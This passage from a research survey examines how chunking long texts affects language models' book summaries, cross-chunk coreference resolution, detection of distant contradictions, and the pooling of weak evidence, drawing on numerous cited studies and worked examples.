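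Kim and Kim (2025), in *NexusSum*, also got better results from splitting, using Mistral Large on film scripts of about 40,000 tokens. The model first rewrote the dialogue as prose. Summarizing the rewritten script all at once scored 57.3 for similarity to a human summary, while summarizing it eight scenes at a time and joining the results scored 62.1. The joined summaries were probably longer, which can affect such scores. On novels, their full system beat the whole-text method by 24 points, but it also controlled summary length, and the average novel was too long for the model's context window.

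As Xu and colleagues found with other tasks, whether splitting helps depends partly on how well the model reads long texts.

None of these studies has a current model summarize the same new books in all three ways (whole, merged and updated) at equal length, and has people who know the books check the summaries for both errors and omissions. Such a study need not be expensive, since checking cost $40 per summary in FABLES, and at that rate checking three methods on 26 books would cost about $3,100.

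### What survives the chunk summaries

Summaries of split books retain major events fairly well, especially with updating. In the GPT-4-Turbo comparison, updating lowered the score for events by only 0.10 points, while merging lowered it by 0.34, its largest loss on any of the four measures. But Llama's merged summaries contained more of the facts that experts considered worth including than the summaries it wrote from the whole text at once. Still, annotators in FABLES found key events missing from between a third and two thirds of each model's summaries. Claude 3 Opus's summaries had these gaps too, so larger chunks don't guarantee that a summary will include every key event.

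With updating, a character's personality and relationships suffer more than events do, but with merging they suffer less. Updating lowered scores by 0.56 points for personality and 0.36 for relationships, while merging lowered each by about 0.2. This evidence is moderate, since it comes from one older model and another model did the scoring. In *BookWorm* (2024), however, merging did worse than searching the book for relevant passages, both for describing characters and for analysing them. But searching for a character requires knowing in advance what to look for, and a general summary has to be written without that information.

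The evidence on motives is weak. The percentages in Yuan and colleagues' table fit a test of 162 questions, so updating beat reading the whole novel by about seven questions, which could easily be chance. The range for improvement is also narrow. On the full set of 126 novels, the model answered 41% correctly with no description and 63% with the experts' description. Removing the events from GPT-4-Turbo's descriptions lowered the score from 58% to 49%, while removing the personality section made almost no difference, so a model can often infer a character's motives from a summary that keeps the character's actions.

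Splitting a book into chunks probably makes its summary less accurate about the order of events. In FABLES, the two models with large chunks drew the fewest complaints about chronology, which makes sense because a model that reads one chunk at a time may not recognize a flashback. But no experiment has isolated the effect by changing only the chunk size.

Reading the whole book seems to make summaries worse only in what they emphasize. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, Claude 2 left out the first generation of a family saga and concentrated on the end. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries in FABLES also overemphasized the ending.

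Newer models still put extra emphasis on endings. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarize 150 novels. They matched each sentence of these summaries, and of the human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia, to the chapters it described. On a scale from 0 (the start of the book) to 1 (the end), the average position was 0.54 for the human summaries and 0.57 for the models when they had the full text, a difference of about one chapter in a typical 32-chapter novel. When the models had only the title and author, the average was 0.53, so the extra emphasis on endings seems to come from reading the text.

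The novels were old and famous, so models may remember them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that for a few classics, such as *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, models often wrote better summaries from memory than from the full text. Hicke and colleagues didn't test splitting. Tree merging should reduce the bias because it summarizes every part of the book separately at the bottom level, but this is an inference from how the method works.

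### Why importance does not compose

Themes are the hardest case, because a reader that sees only one chunk can judge only what matters within that chunk. Suppose a short novel has four chapters, and each chapter summary has room for two items. Each item is scored by its importance within its chapter.

| Chapter | Most important | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anna inherits a hotel (9) | Her brother contests the will (6) | She lies to a clerk about her age (4) |
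| 2 | A guest disappears (8) | A storm damages the roof (7) | She lies to a guest about a bill (4) |
| 3 | The police search the hotel (8) | Her brother moves out (6) | She lies to the police about a letter (4) |
| 4 | The guest returns (9) | Anna sells the hotel (8) | She lies to the buyer about the roof (4) |

The novel is about a woman who can't stop lying, but each chapter summary keeps only the first two items, so the combiner receives eight events and none of her lies. If importance adds up across chapters, the lying scores 16, while no single event scores more than 9. Every summary is accurate and keeps the right items for its chapter, yet the combiner can't recover the book's main theme.

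Real models are less strict and might occasionally mention a lie. If each reader did so one time in four, at least one lie would reach the combiner 68% of the time. But usually only one would, and the combiner would have little reason to rank it above a missing guest. Updating has the same weakness, because if the model drops the lie in chapter 1, the lie in chapter 2 looks like the first.

Someone who reads the whole novel can notice the pattern but may still miss it. Kim and colleagues report that all five of their models often left out themes, including the models that worked with large chunks. Claims about themes are also hard to check. One annotator could tell at once whether such a claim was true but struggled to find a quotation to prove it, and another said that the right citation would sometimes be the whole book. The argument that splitting loses themes is therefore stronger than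 the experimental evidence for it.

The same mechanism can also make trivial things look important. When the last chunk of a book is mostly acknowledgements, they are the most important thing in that chunk. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* ends with the author's thanks to her agents, editors and cover designer. Material from outside the story affected 19% to 35% of the summaries from each model except Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo had this problem even with its large chunks, so splitting is only part of the cause.

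One possible fix is to have readers report minor items with a score and have a program add up the scores. *BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this to choose questions for testing summaries. A model reads a book in pieces of 1,200 characters and scores each relationship it finds from 1 to 10. The program adds up each relationship's scores across the book and keeps the relationships that total at least 10, so a friendship that scores 2 in each of five pieces is kept.

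The program might drop Anna's lying, because she lies to a different person in each chapter. It would record four relationships with a score of 4 each and discard them all, unless a reader had made dishonesty a separate entry.

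## Tracking people and things across pieces

A program that combines several readers' reports about a character first has to identify which reports are about the same character. In another invented novel, split into three chunks, "the doctor" rents a house by the river in the first, Anna hides some letters from her brother in the second, and "she" burns them in the third. Someone who reads the whole book knows that this is one woman, because the mayor remarks to Anna that the village has no other doctor. A program given only one short summary per chunk may count three women, especially if the mayor's remark seemed too trivial to report.

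*Coreference resolution* is the task of grouping all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Each expression is a *mention*, and each group is a *chain*.

Cutting a text into pieces separates few pronouns from the words that explain them. Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor (2019), in *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature*, marked the mentions in passages of about 2,100 tokens from 100 novels. For 95% of pronouns, the previous mention of the same person or thing was at most nine mentions back. That is about 65 tokens, since these texts have a mention roughly every seven tokens. The figure was 78 mentions for names and 101 for phrases such as "the doctor". Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, marked three whole French novels, where the longest 1% of gaps for names and such phrases exceeded 1,700 mentions, or about 12,000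 tokens. Someone reading a single piece can therefore usually work out that "she" refers to the doctor, but may be unable to tell that the doctor is the Anna named in an earlier piece.

### Merging two people or splitting one

Suppose a book mentions Anna 100 times and her sister Clara 100 times. One wrong link between their chains of mentions creates 10,000 false pairs, and the system attributes everything Clara does to Anna. If the system instead misses the link between the two halves of Anna's chain, it loses 2,500 true pairs and treats the woman who rented the house and the woman who burned the letters as different people.

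*BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. Miss Bingley's brother loves Jane Bennet, but Miss Bingley wants him to marry Miss Darcy. A program linked "her brother" to Mr Darcy, and the next step then linked "him" to Mr Darcy too, which meant that Miss Bingley wanted Mr Darcy to marry his own sister. When a language model removed the first wrong link, the next step correctly linked "him" to Mr Bingley.

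The usual score for coreference, *CoNLL F1*, averages three measures. Each combines *precision* (how much of the system's output is right) with *recall* (how much of the right answer that output includes).

- *MUC* counts links. A chain of 100 mentions needs 99 links to hold it together.
- *B³* goes through the mentions one by one. If *G* is a mention's true chain and *S* is the chain the system put it in, precision is the average of |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*S*| and recall is the average of |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*|.
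- *CEAF* pairs each true chain with at most one of the system's chains and measures how well the two match. A minor character counts as much as the hero.

Here is what the two mistakes cost in the book about the sisters, if the system gets everything else right and a perfect score is 100:

| Mistake | MUC | B³ | CEAF | CoNLL F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna and Clara merged | 99.7 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 70.3 |
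| Anna split into two halves | 99.7 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 84.0 |

Either mistake barely changes the MUC score, because each involves only one link out of about 200. A high MUC score for a whole book is therefore no evidence that the system has kept the characters apart.

### Two ways to join the chunks

One way to track people and things across chunks is to group the mentions within each chunk and then merge groups across chunks. In *xCoRe*, Martinelli, Gatti and Navigli (2025) present a system that finds and groups the mentions in each chunk, then condenses each group into a list of numbers. A trained classifier uses these lists to estimate the probability that two groups from different chunks refer to the same person or thing. The system joins a group to its most likely match if the probability is above one half.

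The system scored 78.2 on Bamman and colleagues' uncut passages. When each passage was split into 20 pieces of about 100 tokens, it scored 27.1 without the merging step and 72.4 with it, so merging recovered almost 90% of the loss.

The other way is to read in order and keep a list of entities. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Ignore*, gave their model a list with a fixed number of slots. The model matches each new mention to an entity on the list or opens a new slot. When the list is full, it drops the entity it predicts will have the fewest further mentions.

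On the same collection, this model scored 70.3 with five slots, 74.7 with ten and 75.1 with twenty, compared with 76.5 for an unlimited list. A short list works because most entities soon disappear for good. One passage had 199 entities, but no passage had more than 18 at once that had already appeared and would appear again. With five slots, a simpler version that could drop only the entity unmentioned for longest scored 57.8, so the choice of which entity to drop matters a great deal when slots are few. The model's encoding of each mention also drew on the words after it, which gave it some help in predicting which entities would return.

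### From short windows to whole books

A 2,100-token passage is too short to test whether a system can track a character who is absent for a hundred pages. BookCoref tests this harder case on three books that people labeled by hand, *Animal Farm*, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*. It covers only characters. Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues trained three systems on 50 other books with automatic labels, then ran each one on the whole test books and on separate windows of 1,500 tokens. Longdoc is a successor to Toshniwal and colleagues' model with an unlimited list. Dual cache keeps two lists of 25 entities, one for recent entities and one for frequent ones. Maverick-xl finds mentions in windows of 4,000 tokens and then links them across the whole book. The last column scores the output of the whole-book run one window at a time.

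| System | Whole books | Separate windows | Whole-book output, scored by window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longdoc | 67.0 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Maverick-xl | 61.0 | 82.2 | 73.4 |
| Dual cache | 52.5 | 77.3 | 75.2 |

Scored window by window, Longdoc did almost as well when it had read the whole book as when it had read each window alone, but its score for the whole book was nine points lower. The gap may arise because the standard measures are too harsh on long texts, as Martinelli and colleagues suspect. It could also come from real confusion about identity, because scoring by window doesn't test whether the Elizabeth of chapter 1 and the Elizabeth of chapter 40 are in the same chain. Longdoc's scores for whole books, 93.5 on MUC and 45.3 on CEAF, look much like those of the merged sisters.

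The French novels show a similar decline. Bourgois and Poibeau's system scored 65.2 on the three whole novels and 79.6 on 2,000-token excerpts from other books, with mentions already marked in both cases. Distance explains only some of its mistakes, because the right antecedent was within the range it searched in 83% of the cases where it linked a mention to the wrong antecedent or to none.

One remedy applies local evidence across the whole book. If every comparison of nearby mentions suggests that "Sir Ralph Brown" and "Raphael" are the same man, the system links those names everywhere. A phrase such as "Ralph and Mr. Delmare" shows that the two are different men, so the system never merges those two names. In texts of more than 20,000 tokens, this method raised the B³ score by five to ten points.

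xCoRe scored 63.0 on the BookCoref books, and a further test helps to locate the trouble. When the team supplied the correct groups within every chunk, so that only merging remained, the score was still just 78.4. Perfect chunk readers would therefore not have been enough. The test doesn't show whether the groups lacked the necessary information or the merging step used it badly.

The books have about 22 characters each. xCoRe produced 45 chains per book on average and Longdoc 14, so xCoRe mostly split characters across chains and Longdoc mostly merged them. Because Longdoc scored higher, Martinelli and colleagues conclude that splitting hurts the score more. I doubt this holds for each mistake, because xCoRe had about 23 chains too many and Longdoc only about eight too few, and in the example of the sisters the merge lowered the score more than the split.

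The best result on these books came from a method that started with a list of the characters. BookCoref built the method to label its training books, and took the characters' names from study guides and Wikidata. The method links names in the text to the list, has a language model remove doubtful links, and then adds pronouns and other mentions separately in each 1,500-word window. Every window uses the same list, so merging the windows only requires collecting the mentions under each name. This scored 77.7. A second pass over ten windows at a time raised the score to 80.5, partly by linking mentions like "his sister" in a window that never names Georgiana Darcy. The comparison with Longdoc's 67.0 is somewhat unfair, because the list also gives the system the set of people to track.

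### Separate documents and newer models

News reports about the same event raise the same problem, and they have no shared author to keep names consistent. On ECB+, a collection of 996 articles sorted by topic, xCoRe scored 58.9 with one article per topic, 50.1 with two and 40.3 with all of them. Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a mention, because ECB+ labels people and things only if they take part in an event. When the mentions were supplied, the score rose to 73.8.

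*Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 27 collections of texts. The best specialized system scored 77.1, and the best language model trained for the task scored 74.3. A year earlier the gap had been 13 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had only instructions and a few examples, and scored 46.2, below the organizers' baseline of 54.5. Nobody entered a larger Claude model or an agent that could go back and revise its work, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

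One entry read 500 to 700 characters at a time and kept a list of up to 30 entities, ranked by how often and how recently they had appeared. It averaged 68.7 but fell to 54.9 on a set of long French literary texts, where the best language model scored 80.2. That model also worked through the text a few sentences at a time, so reading in small pieces doesn't by itself explain the drop. But the model was about twice as large as the entry and had extra training on each collection.

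### How much a list of entities helps

Bourgois and Poibeau used their chains to work out the gender of the character behind each mention. Rules based on first names and words like "Mrs" were almost always right, but they found only 38% of the mentions of male characters and 47% of those of female characters. Giving every mention in a chain the majority gender of that chain raised these shares to 92% and 93%, but lowered precision from about 99% to 95% for men and 90% for women. A majority vote can still be right when a few mentions are in the wrong chain, but a single misplaced mention can give the wrong answer to a question about who burned the letters.

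For question answering, *Bridging Context Gaps* (2024) proposes first replacing each mention in a chain with a representative name from that chain. "She burned them" might become "Anna burned the letters", which a chunk reader can understand without the earlier chunks. If a chain contains only pronouns, the text stays as it is. The replacement can hide a wrong merge, because a reader who sees "Clara burned the letters" has no ambiguous pronoun to question.

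Some questions require more than a record of who each character is. *Narrative World Model* (2026) describes a novel in which a silent weapons teacher turns out to be a famous blind swordsman. The question was what readers hadn't been told about him and how the revelation changed two suspicions. One memory system had repeatedly stored the fact that he teaches the class, and the model using it declined to answer. A system with separate entries for revelations and for changes in a character answered correctly. This is a single example from that system's designers, so it doesn't show how often the extra entries help.

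### Identities that the list cannot settle

In *Great Expectations*, Pip meets a convict as a child and later receives money from an unknown benefactor, who turns out to be the same man. Bamman and colleagues put the convict and the benefactor in one chain, because someone who has finished the book knows this. Kim, Lee and Lee (2024) label 50 Korean works of fiction in two ways in *KoCoNovel*, as things appear to the reader along the way and as they turn out. In one story, two lovers called Taehoon and Kyungsuk prove to be voices in a one-woman show by a Ms B, so the first version has three people and the second has one.

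Whether to treat the convict and the benefactor in *Great Expectations* as one person depends on the question. If they are permanently merged, there is no way to explain what Pip believed in the middle of the book. It is safer to keep two separate chains of mentions and record where the text reveals the connection.

An unreliable narrator can leave a character's identity unclear even to someone who has the whole book. In the KoCoNovel guidelines, the answer to whether a ghost the protagonist mistakenly sees is a character is "maybe", because it depends on what the ghost turns out to be. If the book never makes this clear, rereading it won't establish the correct coreference chain.

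Names can also pass from one person to another, or one person can change names. *Extraction and Analysis of Fictional Character Networks* (2019) describes rules that keep a program from grouping names with different titles, such as Miss and Mrs. These rules prevent some false merges, but they would also treat a woman who marries halfway through the book as two people. Job titles are riskier in an investigation. In the depot report, "the night technician" asked for a blank log sheet on 6 May, and nothing shows who was on duty that night. A system that treats the title as another name for Ms Okafor, who worked on the night of 4 May, makes her the main suspect in a forgery.

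Groupings of mentions from separate chunks combine well when all the chunk readers share a list of names and each name refers to the same person or thing throughout. If a chunk gives no name, its reader can report "an unnamed woman with letters" and the place in the text, so that someone can look again once a name turns up. But such a list stays short only if it leaves most things out, and BookCoref's covers only characters. One system that merged chunks in a tree scored just 42.8 on the BookCoref books, which Martinelli and colleagues attribute to its dropping everything mentioned only once in a chunk. It would have dropped the cabinet, mentioned once in chunk 1, and the "something" that blocked the vent, mentioned once in chunk 4, so both would remain only in the original text.

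## Contradictions between distant passages

A reader can tell whether two passages conflict only by seeing both, or a faithful account of each. A report with 200 passages contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If 20 readers take ten consecutive passages each, every reader sees 45 pairs, and together they see 900. No reader sees both passages in the other 19,000 pairs, which are over 95% of the total. Larger chunks reduce this share, but even if two readers take half the report each, just over half of the pairs are still split between them.

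Real contradictions are spread unevenly over the pairs of passages in a document. Most pairs are unrelated, and writers usually put related facts close together, where a slip is easier to notice. But writers forget what they wrote 200 pages earlier, and long documents often have several authors who revise different parts at different times.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart contradictory passages were in stories written by language models. The average gap was 31% of the story's length for contradictions about geography and 30% for contradictions about dates, but only 5% for slips in narrative perspective. Two points picked at random from a text are on average a third of its length apart, so the contradictions about geography and dates were nearly as far apart as random points. These figures cover only the errors that an automatic checker detected.

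### Conflicts that no pair reveals

The two statements about the depot's generator conflict directly, but the depot's box numbers conflict only as a set. Comparisons can conflict in the same way. If page 5 says that Anna is older than Ben, page 80 that Ben is older than Clara, and page 160 that Clara is older than Anna, any two of these can be true but not all three. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, call three texts that conflict only when read together a "conditional contradiction". There are about 1.3 million groups of three among 200 passages. If 20 readers take ten passages each, together they see only 2,400 of those groups, less than 0.2%. Checking every group of three wouldn't be enough either, because a cycle of comparisons can include any number of people, and with ten people, any nine of the ten statements are consistent.

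A passage can also break a rule that the document states only once. A contract may define "working day" on page 2 to exclude Saturdays, then set a timetable on page 90 that works only if Saturdays count. The planted conflicts in *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test on contracts, include terms with inconsistent definitions. A novel may say in chapter 1 that spells fail over running water, then have somebody cast one from a rowing boat in chapter 30. Those two passages share hardly any words, so a search for similar passages could easily miss them.

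Once someone has identified a document's rules, the search for passages that break them can be divided fairly well among readers of separate chunks. Each reader gets a copy of every rule. With five rules and 200 passages, this takes 1,000 checks, whereas comparing every pair of passages would take 19,900. But some rules are never written down. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) asked models to retell fairy tales in a modern setting. If a horse still talks to its owner and nobody reacts, the retelling breaks a rule of its world that no sentence states.

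Their definition of a continuity error covers all of these cases. Let *F* be everything that is true in the story and φ one statement in it. Then φ is a continuity error if

*F* without φ ⇒ not φ

In words, the rest of the story implies that φ is false. This implication may depend on any number of statements. A fuller version also includes what readers take for granted about the world.

### Four ways to look for contradictions

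The simplest method is to give a model the whole text and ask for every contradiction. This takes one reading, and the model can compare any two passages. But it has no procedure for working through the pairs, and on long texts it reports only some of the contradictions. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, noticed this when a model judged stories written by an early version of their system. As story length increased from 20,000 to 50,000 words, the model reported about 40% fewer contradictions per 10,000 words, although the writing had not improved.

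To fix this, Wan and Chen put a marker in the story and ask the model only for contradictions whose later half comes after it, in roughly the last 10,000 words. The model still reads everything before the marker as evidence. They use this to score the end of each story, but someone could check all of a 100,000-word story by moving the marker in ten steps. The model would read the first 10,000 words, then the first 20,000, and so on up to 100,000. It would read 550,000 words in total, five and a half times the length of the story, and would be asked to check each pair of passages exactly once.

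Alternatively, chunk readers can turn their text into short claims to be compared, but this produces a great many claims. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o split 10,000 blocks of text into single facts and got 89,300. Comparing each with every other would take about four billion comparisons. Recursive models can read every pair of a few dozen large chunks, but with this many claims, a system has to search for pairs likely to conflict before comparing them.

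Such a search misses few contradictions when both passages plainly concern the same subject. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a similarity filter missed only one of 211 conflicting chunks. It would probably do worse on the spell and the rowing boat, which don't plainly share a subject.

Grouping the claims by person or thing, as SLIDERS does with its table rows, reduces the work further. If 200 passages yield 1,000 claims, there are 499,500 pairs to compare. If those claims divide evenly among 50 headings, only 9,500 pairs share a heading. But putting claims about two people under one heading produces false conflicts, and splitting one person's claims between two headings hides real ones.

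An index used to check for contradictions must also keep its old entries. Wan and Chen's system records each character's location, possessions and knowledge, and overwrites the record as the story goes on. This suits a writer, who needs to know where everyone is now, but a checker also needs the old location to see whether the character could have got from there to the new one.

A timeline arranges the claims by date. Semnani and colleagues found a Wikipedia table that dates the creation of a French dukedom 23 years too early, which is the year its holder was born. A timeline would put the table's date next to the correct one, 1515. It can also catch joint conflicts, if a program treats each statement as a limit on the time between two events. Suppose a van left the depot at nine or later (page 3), the drive takes at least four hours (page 40), and the van arrived before noon (page 90). With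 *L* for the hour of departure and *A* for the hour of arrival,

*L* ≥ 9, *A* − *L* ≥ 4, *A* < 12

The first two together imply *A* ≥ 13, which contradicts the third. Standard algorithms find such contradictions without trying every group of statements, in a number of steps at most proportional to the number of events times the number of statements. The same algorithms would find the ring of ages. But somebody has to translate the text into limits correctly, recognize flashbacks, and decide how to treat phrases like "some time later". The algorithms also miss conflicts that don't involve time or order.

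### What an extracted claim leaves out

Suppose one reader's chunk says "The inspector came by ferry that Monday, as he had every week since the bridge closed", and another's says "That Monday a lorry brought the spare parts over the bridge". Asked for the main claims, they might write "The inspector came by ferry on Monday" and "A lorry brought spare parts on Monday". Both claims are accurate, and they don't conflict. The chunks contradict each other about whether the bridge was open, but the first mentions the closure only in passing and the second only implies that the bridge was open. Asking for more claims per sentence would help, but a list that is sure to catch every conflict can't be much shorter than the facts it covers. The same limit applies to finding a company that both halves of a report name.

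Dropping a qualifier can also create a conflict. "Staff may not carry over leave without the director's consent" might become "Staff may not carry over leave", which clashes with a later passage about someone who carried over a week with the director's consent. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in two collections of staff policies, where a rule often stands in one clause and its exception in the next. When GPT-5.1 judged suspicious pairs of clauses by themselves, it raised 29 false alarms in each collection. When it also saw the five clauses on either side, it raised five in one and six in the other. With the extra context, it missed five of the 81 real conflicts it had found in the first collection and none of those it had found in the second.

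Summaries can also introduce contradictions. In one of Sclar and colleagues' fairy tales, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so a sleeping dragon chases the prince. An automatic detector reported contradictions in 31% of the original tales and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. Many of these reports are probably false, given the high rate for the originals, but there is no obvious reason why false reports would be more common for the summaries. A person or model looking for contradictions in chunk summaries should therefore expect to find some that are not in the document.

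Checking extracted facts against their source can remove many false contradictions. Semnani and colleagues kept 1,880 of their 89,300 facts because a first search had found possible contradictions for them. Annotators then discarded every fact that didn't faithfully reflect its source paragraph, which left 955. About half of the facts in a list of apparent contradictions can therefore be extraction errors. The error rate among all extracted facts is probably lower, because a garbled fact is more likely than an accurate one to look like a contradiction.

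### Tests on short texts

The early tests used documents short enough to fit in one or two chunks. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) used GPT-4 to plant a contradiction in each of 449 documents of at most 2,200 tokens, had people check the results, and added 442 documents without contradictions. When asked whether a document contradicted itself, GPT-4 was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, because it identified only 8% of the contradictory documents. When told that a document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, it included the planted one 70% of the time, compared with 16% for random choice. When given one of the two conflicting sentences, it found the other 77% of the time.

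So GPT-4 could often locate the problem but did not report it when asked the open question, which is the one an overseer usually asks. Later models report contradictions more readily. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 79% of the contradictory documents, but also 30% of the clean ones.

In this test, GPT-4 found 89% of the contradictions between sentences more than four sentences apart, but only 63% of those between closer sentences. Li, Raheja and Kumar suspect that the distant contradictions were of easier types, such as mismatched numbers. The texts were also short, so "distant" may mean only half a page apart.

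Sclar and colleagues made their plot holes harder to spot. They took a short story, picked a fact from the first act, and had a model rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false. Then they joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. After people checked the results, 207 flawed stories remained, which the researchers mixed with 207 originals. The stories averaged 731 words. To score on a flawed story, a model had to report an error and identify a correct sentence from each side of the contradiction. Always answering "no error" scores 0.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67 and English students scored 0.68. On a second set, with stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model scored 0.53, hardly better than always answering "no error".

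These models are old now, but one comparison is still useful. The team also ran a small model trained to recognize contradictory sentences on every pair of sentences in each story. It scored 0.04 on the short stories and zero on the long ones. Many sentences that fit together in context seem to contradict each other out of context, so it almost always chose the wrong pair. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but it would still lack the context.

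### Long stories and Wikipedia

Li, Guo and colleagues built a checker for stories of up to 10,000 words that works much like claim extraction. It searches a story for five categories of error, collects suspicious passages, and compares them in pairs. In 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, it found 550, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found 171, but they checked all 200 stories in two days and were paid a dollar a story, so their result is weak evidence of what a careful reader would find.

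The number of contradictions found in a story depends heavily on the checker. Li, Guo and colleagues report about 0.1 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5. Wan and Chen, who adapted the same test, report 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna writing a story in one go. A later model from the same company is unlikely to be about 50 times worse, so most of the difference probably comes from how the stories were checked.

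Contradictions occur naturally in Wikipedia. To check a fact, Semnani and colleagues' system searches for related passages, judges them, and uses what it learns to decide what to look for next. Ordinary fact-checking can stop at the first passage that supports a claim, but this system has to keep searching because another article may contradict it. Of 700 facts picked at random, the system flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. At least 3.3% of the facts were therefore inconsistent, since the system may have missed others. More than half of the inconsistencies the team collected were numerical, and many of those were off by exactly one, often in a year.

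The system works better as an aid to human editors than on its own. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact from the team's test set, it rates the inconsistent one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with the search tools of their choice.

### Whole documents against selected pairs

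Two studies from 2026 come closest to comparing a whole-document reader with a split system. Sami and colleagues planted 100 conflicts in the policies of a local government, which had 1,755 clauses and so about 1.5 million pairs. Their system narrows these down in stages:

1. A model adds a sentence of context to each clause and writes an imaginary clause that would contradict it. For "Employees are not permitted to schedule leave during their final two weeks", it writes that they are permitted to.
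2. A search finds the 25 clauses most similar to the original and its imaginary opposite. This leaves about 31,000 pairs.
3. A cheap model discards the pairs that clearly don't conflict. This leaves 490, which include 92 of the 100 planted conflicts.
4. A stronger model reads each remaining pair with the surrounding clauses. GPT-5.1 confirmed 76 of the planted conflicts, with the five false alarms mentioned above.

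The last step took GPT-5.1 just over a minute. But the system still missed more conflicts when the passages were farther apart. Depending on the model, it found 82% to 94% of the conflicts within a single document and only 55% to 59% of those between documents.

For comparison, Sami and colleagues gave two other models each policy document whole and asked for every contradiction in it. The models found over 90% of the planted conflicts within documents, but at most 14% of the contradictions they reported were real. The team considers this a clear win for splitting, and it is for someone who has to read the reports, but it doesn't show that a model reading the whole document misses more contradictions. The split system had a final stage that rejected false alarms, and the whole-document reports didn't go through that check.

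Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026) got a different result with contracts in *ContraVis*. They planted five conflicts in each of four contracts and had GPT-4.1 look for them, both with the plain text alone and with the text plus a map of links between paragraphs that refer to each other ("see Section 3.2") or have similar wording.

| Length of contract | Plain text: found | Plain text: false alarms | With links: found | With links: false alarms |
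| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 pages | 3 of 5 | 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| 31 pages | 3 of 5 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| 47 pages | 1 of 5 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 4 |
| 55 pages | 1 of 5 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 |

Here the whole-document reader missed most of the conflicts in the longer contracts but raised few false alarms, the reverse of what happened with the policies. The contracts may have been longer than the individual policies, which could explain the difference, but the models and prompts also differed. The links help a good deal, at a cost of $0.21 to $0.82 per contract, but the test is biased in their favour. Sante and colleagues started from the paragraphs with the most links and had GPT-4.1 write each conflict from a group of linked paragraphs, so the conflicts were in places the links already connected. Conflicts between unlinked paragraphs would be a harder test.

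Neither study tests the same model on the same documents both whole and split into chunks, with the same final check on its reports. That comparison would show how many contradictions the model misses because the documents are split.

Planted conflicts may also be easier to find than real ones. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies in which 87% of the conflicts were artificial. They also used their own system to look for real conflicts and confirmed five. In one, two University of South Florida policies require different forms for the same discrimination report. In 750 pages of US Department of Defense personnel rules, people confirmed two conflicts from a shortlist that several models agreed on. All five conflicts are between two clauses, the only kind the system looks for.

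## Arguments whose evidence counts only together

Each oddity in the depot's temperature log has an innocent explanation and makes forgery only slightly more likely. The conclusion depends on how many oddities there are and how they relate to one another.

### Twenty weak hints

The strength of a hint is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the hint is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A hint that appears in 39% of forged logs and 30% of honest ones has a ratio of 1.3. If the hints are independent, the ratios multiply:

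odds after the evidence = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Suppose the odds of forgery start at 1 to 100. One hint with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 raises them to 1.3 to 100, which hardly seems worth reporting. But 1.3²⁰ is about 190, so twenty such hints raise the odds to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66%. Ten hints give 12%, and thirty give 96%.

Now suppose twenty chunk readers each have one hint and report only evidence that at least doubles the odds. No single hint is that strong, so none of them reports anything, and the combiner's odds stay at 1 to 100. Better readers wouldn't help, because these readers followed the rule correctly.

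*ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on questions about detective novels. One small model read each passage with the question and kept the passages that seemed to contain clues, and a second answered from those. The second model got 50.0% right with no filter, 49.0% with an untrained filter that threw out useful clues, and 55.8% after the filter was trained to put more value on keeping clues than on discarding irrelevant passages. The percentages fit a test of 104 questions, so compared with no filter, the untrained filter would have led to one fewer correct answer and the trained filter to six more.

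Groups of agents that can talk to each other also lose this kind of evidence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes tasks in which the facts known to every agent favour a wrong answer. Each of the other facts is known to only one agent, and together these facts support the right answer. A single agent with all the facts can solve the task. But *Consilience* (2026) reports that across 15 models, groups on such tasks kept choosing wrong answers, and that larger or generally stronger models were not reliably better at pooling what they knew.

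### Sending weights instead of summaries

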